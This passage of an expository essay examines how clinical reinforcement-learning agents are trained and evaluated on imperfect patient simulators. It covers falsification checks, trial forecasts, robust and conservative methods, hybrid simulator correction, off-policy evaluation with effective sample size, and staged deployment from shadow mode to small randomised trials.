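Deleting every flagged run would leave too few examples of healthy lungs for training an agent. Only 42 of 160 runs for the healthy female body had no flags, compared with 144 of 160 for the male body with moderate lung disease.

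The atlas tests whether Pulse is stable, not whether its outputs match real patients. A program that always returned a heart rate of 70 and normal blood oxygen would pass all four checks, whatever the ventilator was doing. The checks also miss Pulse's errors in sodium and chloride because they do not cover those measurements. Of the 85 rejections by Cornish and colleagues, 80 concern measurements outside the atlas. Nanini and colleagues present their map as a guide to which runs need review and say that validation would require patient data.

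### Predicting a trial's result

One could object that falsification is too weak to justify using a simulator. Pulse passed 94% of the hypothesis checks in the sepsis test, but that does not make it 94% accurate, because many of the checks had wide limits and Pulse could have failed at most half of them anyway. A simulator that had only learned the clinicians' habits could have passed them all.

The objection is correct that passing a falsification test is not enough to justify using a simulator, but the test is still useful. It uses existing records, puts no patient at risk and gives a developer specific reasons to distrust a prediction. Those reasons hold even if the records are confounded, provided that the patients are representative of those the simulator is meant for. A developer who finds that simulated glucose is too high can decide not to use that simulator for an insulin agent without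 first proving what the right values are. To justify using a simulator, a developer needs evidence from randomly assigned treatments.

A demanding test of a simulator is to predict the result of a randomised trial before anyone knows it. Randomisation removes the confounding, and fixing the prediction in advance stops the modellers from adjusting the simulator until it fits. The prediction should be a number with a margin of error, because companies usually run large trials of treatments they already expect to work, so someone without a simulator could often guess which group will do better.

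Cancer research provides the closest examples. The company Novadiscovery simulated FLAURA2, AstraZeneca's trial of adding chemotherapy to the lung cancer drug osimertinib. *Artificial Intelligence and Anticancer Drug Development* reports that the simulation correctly predicted that patients on the combination would live longer without their cancer progressing. It took a month to set up, while the trial lasted three years. *Advances and critical aspects in cancer treatment development using digital twins* adds that the simulated size of the benefit and median survival times were close to the real ones. These accounts do not establish that the company fixed its figures before the trial's results came out, so the comparison may show how well the simulation fits known results rather than how well it forecasts new ones.

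The second review also describes a study of eight randomised trials that compared chemotherapy regimens. The modelling teams knew the results of the first four trials but not the last four, and the review reports that the simulated rates of tumour response agreed well with the real ones. Although all the results already existed, the modellers could not tune their simulator to the four they did not know, so those four predictions are better evidence than the FLAURA2 comparison.

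Developers more often test a simulator on a finished trial that they did not use to fit it. *Knowledge-based mechanistic modeling accurately predicts disease progression with gefitinib* reports such a test of a lung cancer model on the Lux-Lung 7 trial. In 99.4% of statistical comparisons, the simulated and real times until the cancer progressed did not differ significantly. This is limited evidence that the model is accurate, because small groups often show no significant difference even when a model is wrong. The model also covered only gefitinib, so the test could not show whether it would predict the difference between two drugs.

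*Comparing the Efficacy of Two Generations of EGFR-TKIs* compared two drugs without refitting its model. The simulated median time to progression was 20 months with osimertinib and 11 with gefitinib, while a study of past patients had found 18.1 and 10.7 months. But the patients in that study had not received their drugs at random, so confounding could have affected the difference it found. The study's figures also counted deaths, while the simulated ones counted only progression.

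A trial can confirm a simulator's forecast only to within the trial's margin of error. Suppose a simulator predicts that a treatment will raise survival from 70% to 75%, and a trial with 1,000 patients in each group finds exactly that. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, so a simulator that predicted an improvement of 2 points or 8 points would also have passed. The trial also wouldn't show whether the simulator is right about other doses, or about whether the treatment helps some patients while harming others.

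The most relevant trial for a clinical agent would treat patients under the agent's own policy. Before enrolling anyone, the agent's developers could publish the simulator's forecast of those patients' outcomes, then compare it with what happened. A trial without a control group, like RL-DITR's trial of insulin dosing, could test a forecast of average blood glucose under the policy. Testing a forecast of how much the policy improves on usual care would require a randomised control group and a separate simulator prediction for that group.

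## Training and evaluating agents when the simulator is known to be wrong

Before developers can test a policy in a trial, they usually have to train it on a simulator they know is inaccurate. They can vary the simulator, plan for the worst case, discourage treatments with little data behind them, or correct the simulator with real records.

### Training across many simulators

To train across varied simulators, a developer lists the quantities that may be wrong, such as how strongly patients respond to a drug, and gives each a range. The program draws new values for each simulated patient and keeps them for the whole stay. The agent learns the policy with the best average score over the draws. Luo and colleagues built this kind of variation into DTR-Bench.

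The method assumes that real patients resemble the simulated patients it draws, and that it draws common types often. In the invented example below, the agent can't tell before treatment how a patient will respond. Of the real patients in the example, 20% respond weakly, 75% typically and 5% strongly.

| Dose | Weak response | Typical response | Strong response | Average with equal draws | Average for real patients |
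|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Half | 74% | 78% | 72% | 74.7% | 76.9% |
| Full | 78% | 84% | 55% | 72.3% | 81.4% |

An agent that meets the three types equally often will choose the half dose, although the full dose would save 4.5 more patients in every 100.

Varied simulators can also share an error. If a developer fit fifty networks to the records in the fluid example, all fifty would predict about 90% survival with a large volume instead of the true 65%, because none of them would have data on weak hearts.

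### Planning for the worst case

A worst-case method picks the policy whose lowest result across the range is highest. In the table this is the half dose, with which survival never falls below 72%, while with the full dose it can fall to 55%. This protects the 5% of patients who respond strongly, but the other 95% get too little of the drug, and overall survival is 76.9% instead of 81.4%.

The result depends heavily on the range of responses the developer includes. If the developer adds an even stronger response, with 60% survival on the half dose and 30% on the full dose, the worst-case policy gives nobody the drug. Survival then falls to 70%, even if no real patient responds that way.

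If the range is too narrow, the guarantee doesn't cover the real patients. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, set the range with a factor $\Lambda$ when they evaluate a policy. If $P$ is the transition probability estimated from records and $U$ the one the policy may face, they require

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{U(s' \mid s, a)}{P(s' \mid s, a)} \le \Lambda.$$

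For a single decision with an estimated survival rate of $p$, the lowest survival rate that $\Lambda$ allows is the larger of $p/\Lambda$ and $1 - \Lambda(1-p)$. In the fluid example, the records show that 10% of patients who received a large volume died, but 35% would die if everyone received it. $\Lambda$ therefore has to be at least 3.5 for the range to include the true death rate. At 3.5, the lowest survival rate is 65% with a large volume and 17% with a small one, so the worst-case policy still gives everyone a large volume.

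Using the same factor for both treatments can never reverse their order in this example. Bennett and colleagues allow a different factor for each state and action, but the developer has to choose these factors and would need to suspect the large volume in particular. Their method also assumes that any hidden variable changes independently from step to step, whereas a weak heart lasts for the whole stay.

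### Penalising treatments with little data

Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that clinicians rarely took. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity that training minimises as

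$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - \hat{B}Q(s,a)\right)^2\right] + \beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right).$$

Here $D$ is the set of records, and $\hat{B}Q$ is an updated estimate based on the immediate reward and the value of the next state. The first term fits $Q$ to the records. The second lowers $Q$ for actions drawn from $\mu$, which may be random doses, and raises it for doses clinicians gave. A larger $\beta$ makes the agent more cautious. The penalty would work against errors like GYMIC's guaranteed cures.

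A developer can also limit the policy directly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes training the simulator against a policy chosen to expose its errors, then searching for the best policy that stays close to the data.

Both approaches assume that the records give the right value for common treatments. Half the patients in the fluid example received a large volume, so the penalty would barely affect that treatment. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that conservative Q-learning can't correct for hidden confounding. The penalty also makes an agent less likely to discover that a rare treatment is better.

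### Correcting a simulator with records

Hybrid methods use both a simulator and real records. One of them, HyMOPO, runs the simulator from each recorded state with the recorded action and compares the predicted next state with the real one. A network learns the difference, and the corrected prediction is

$$\hat{s}' = s'_{\text{sim}}(s,a) + f(s,a).$$

Another method, H2O, leaves the simulator unchanged but adjusts the values the agent learns from it, based on how much the simulated transitions differ from real ones.

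Hybrid methods treat the records as right wherever they disagree with the simulator. Suppose a physiological simulator correctly predicts that 65% of patients would survive if everyone received a large volume, but the records show 90% survival. A correction like HyMOPO's would add 25 points to the simulator's prediction, making it wrong.

Shin and colleagues' method, TreatStitch, creates synthetic records by joining the start of one real patient's record to the end of another's at a point where the two patients were in similar states. If it can't find a close enough match, it generates a short bridge between the two. It favours beginnings from patients who did badly and endings from patients who did well. In the fluid example, it could join the record of a patient with a weak heart who was deteriorating on a small volume to that of a patient with a strong heart who recovered on a large volume.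 An agent trained on the joined record would learn to give more fluid to patients like the first.

### Hybrid methods on B4MRL

Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit (2024), in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators*, built a set of tests called B4MRL to find out when hybrid methods fail. The tests use simulated robots and cars, so the researchers can measure the true score of any policy. They cover four challenges:

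- **Modelling error.** The training simulator has the wrong physics, such as twice the normal gravity.
- **Partial observation.** The agent receives noisy measurements, or one variable is missing.
- **Mismatched actions.** The simulator adds random noise to the agent's actions, while the recorded actions have none.
- **Hidden confounding.** The controller that produced the records used information that the researchers then removed or blurred.

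The main results are for a running robot and cover all the challenges except mismatched actions. With the wrong gravity and records of moderate quality, HyMOPO and H2O both beat an agent trained only on the simulator and one trained only on the records. With noisy observations and records of random actions, both did worse than the simulator-only agent. When the records included expert control and the simulator gave only partial observations, HyMOPO did worse than the records-only agent, and H2O did worse than both single-source agents.

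Hidden confounding caused the largest failures. The records included expert control, and the simulator had the wrong gravity. The scores below run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert.

| Method | Trained on | Weak confounding | Strong confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Simulator | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| TD3-BC | Records | 91.4 | 74.3 |
| H2O | Both | 34.3 | 18.7 |
| HyMOPO | Both | 99.3 | 27.0 |

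When confounding was strong, using either source alone worked better than combining them with HyMOPO. Linial and colleagues trained each method only three times, and results from a robot are a poor guide to how much worse the combination would do in medicine. But clinicians routinely act on things they don't record, so hospital data are likely to be confounded too.

Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) combines records with several simulators that differ in accuracy and cost. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* uses confounded records only to guide an agent that then learns by acting. That helps in robotics, but a medical agent would have to practise on patients or return to a simulator. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies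 with Guarantees* (2026) develops methods for learning from confounded records and tests them on benchmarks and synthetic and partly synthetic data. Such guarantees hold only under assumptions about the hidden factors, and a hospital would have to justify those assumptions.

### How few patients an estimate can depend on

Developers who don't trust the simulator's score often turn to off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance weighting, gives each past patient $i$ the weight

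$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the clinicians' behaviour policy. If $G_i$ is the patient's total reward, the weighted estimate is $\sum_i w_i G_i / \sum_i w_i$. Patients whose treatment was likely under the new policy but unusual for clinicians count most.

Suppose 10,000 patients each have ten decisions, and the new policy always picks one particular dose. If clinicians chose that dose 80% of the time at each decision, about 1,070 patients match the policy throughout. If they chose it half the time, only about ten do. All other patients have a weight of zero, so one more death among those ten would lower estimated survival by 10 percentage points.

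The *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, measures this loss when the weights are unequal. Sun and Tang's estimate for their hourly sepsis policy had an effective sample size of only 48 stays.

More patients would reduce the random error but not the confounding. In the fluid example, half the patients received a large volume, and 90% of them survived. Importance weighting therefore estimates 90% survival for a policy of giving everyone a large volume, the same wrong answer as the simulator.

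The weights also require an accurate record of what each patient received. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, study evaluation when the true actions are hidden and use the patient's next state as evidence of what those actions were. They applied their estimator to sepsis records from MIMIC-III.

### Estimated and true scores in EpiCare

In *EpiCare*, Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) used simulated patients to check estimates of how well treatment policies perform, because they could measure the policies' true results. They generated eight artificial diseases, each with hidden stages and 16 possible treatments. For each disease, they simulated a trial that chose treatments at random, giving effective ones more often, and trained policies on 131,072 patients. They then estimated each policy's score from another 131,072 patients and compared it with the policy's actual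 score on 1,000 new ones.

The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimates. Plain weighting divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. The estimates in the last column come from a regression model of the rewards instead of weights.

| Training method | Plain weighting | Weighted estimate | Regression model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the recorded treatments | 2.3 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
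| Implicit Q-learning | 37.1 | 35.0 | 46.9 |
| TD3+BC | 81.0 | 36.2 | 50.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 37.7 | 10.7 | 106.4 |

On one of the diseases, the imitation policy scored 24.4, implicit Q-learning 76.5 and conservative Q-learning 79.4. An estimate with an error of 10.7 would usually be enough to tell that conservative Q-learning was better than imitation, but not whether it was better than implicit Q-learning. A developer with only hospital records also wouldn't know which estimate had the small error.

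These errors arose even though treatment was assigned at random, so confounding did not cause them, and the test sets were far larger than most clinical datasets. Hargrave and colleagues expect the estimates to do worse on real patients. However, they tested only one setting of the program that generates the diseases, and another might be easier. The first training method to beat their simulated standard of care needed 2,048 patients, while the largest real trial of this design had 2,876.

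### PROP-RL and a more cautious procedure

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025), Lee, Tang and colleagues proposed PROP-RL, a standard procedure for learning from hospital records. They applied it to loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, using 36,570 admissions at a Michigan hospital. The agent decides once a day whether to give a loop diuretic.

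The researchers divided the records from 2015 to 2018 into training and validation sets in ten ways and chose the settings that did well across the ten splits. They penalised uncertain predictions, avoided actions clinicians rarely took, and rejected policies with a small effective sample size. They kept the 2019 records for a final test.

They also made the policy defer to clinicians wherever the choice seemed to make little difference. The final policy deferred in 36 of its 60 patient states, recommended the clinicians' majority choice in 22, and recommended something else in two. Without deferral, every policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation set.

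In the 2019 records, the policy's estimated mortality was 5.7%, compared with 6.2% for clinicians. The effective sample size was unusually high, at about 3,170 out of 6,805, but the 95% interval for the difference ranged from a 0.03-percentage-point increase in mortality to a 1.05-point reduction. Among patients who passed through either of the two divergent states, estimated mortality was 2.2% under the policy and 3.8% under clinicians, and the interval for the reduction was 0.4 to 2.8 points.

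In those two states, the policy always gives the drug, but clinicians gave it about a third of the time. The patients tended to be older, with mild kidney impairment, which may explain the clinicians' caution. If clinicians withheld the drug from the frailest of them for reasons missing from the chart, the benefit would look larger than it is. Lee, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some confounding may remain and say such estimates should be used only to choose policies for prospective studies.

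### Whether medDreamer's evaluation is independent

medDreamer, the patient simulator that preserves gaps in measurements, also has its own way of mixing real and simulated data. Xu and colleagues first train a network to predict a patient's next state and reward. In the first phase of policy training, the agent learns from 50 steps of a real record followed by ten imagined ones. In the second, it starts from recorded states and learns only from imagined courses of 15 steps.

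The first phase is meant to keep the policy close to real care, but in the paper's comparison, a policy trained only on the second phase scored the same as the full version on both measures. Either the first phase adds little or those measures can't detect what it adds.

The mortality estimates depend on the model. Xu and colleagues relate the predicted reward of past treatment to the deaths that followed, then use that relationship to convert the new policy's predicted reward into a death rate. If the model overestimates the benefit of moderate vasopressor doses, the agent will recommend them more often, its predicted reward will rise, and its estimated mortality will fall, although no patient has received the extra doses.

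The paper also reports three versions of an importance-weighted score, which rely more on what clinicians did. For sepsis, medDreamer scored highest on two versions, but three methods that learned without a simulator beat it on the third. Xu and colleagues give that version less weight because it can vary widely. For ventilation, medDreamer scored highest on all three. The results table doesn't give effective sample sizes, so readers can't tell how many patients support these scores.

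The sepsis figures are also inconsistent. Estimated mortality is 14.25%, which falls outside the interval printed beside it, 14.6% to 17.5%. Mortality under clinicians' care is about 23.4%, so the reduction is about 9.2 points, not the 11.19 given in the paper's introduction.

Testing the policy in a separately built simulator would reduce this dependence. But if both simulators were built from the same hospital's records, they could share confounding.

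### Measuring the gap in stages

Researchers can measure the performance gap only if some patients receive the policy's recommendations, and staged use limits the risk to them.

The first stage, called silent running or shadow mode, leaves usual care unchanged, so it can't measure the gap. But if the agent disagrees with clinicians far more often than it did on past records, developers should find out why before going further.

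Next, clinicians see the recommendations and approve or reject each one. Patients now receive some of the agent's treatments, but their outcomes depend on both the agent's and the clinicians' decisions. If clinicians reject a third of the recommendations, the simulator's forecast has to include those rejections, or it will be compared with the results of a different policy. Clinicians may also use the agent mainly for patients they consider low-risk, which would make the results look too good.

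A small randomised trial removes that last problem, because chance decides which patients' clinicians receive the advice. Suppose the simulator predicts 80% survival for the agent's advice as clinicians would use it, but 144 of the 200 patients assigned to it (72%) survive. The simulator's estimated error is then 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 14. If the control group also had 200 patients and a similar survival rate, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 9 points. The trial could reveal a large error in the simulator with far fewer patients than it would need to show whether the agent was better than usual care.

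The first trial can be limited to doses that clinicians already disagree about, with a rule for stopping early if patients do worse. Assigning those doses at random would also produce records without confounding, which developers can use to correct the simulator. EpiCare suggests how much such records could help. On one simulated disease, conservative Q-learning scored 79.4 when it learned from random treatment and 54.3 when it learned from the standard of care. The new records would cover only the doses in the trial, so developers would need another trial before letting the agent use a wider range.
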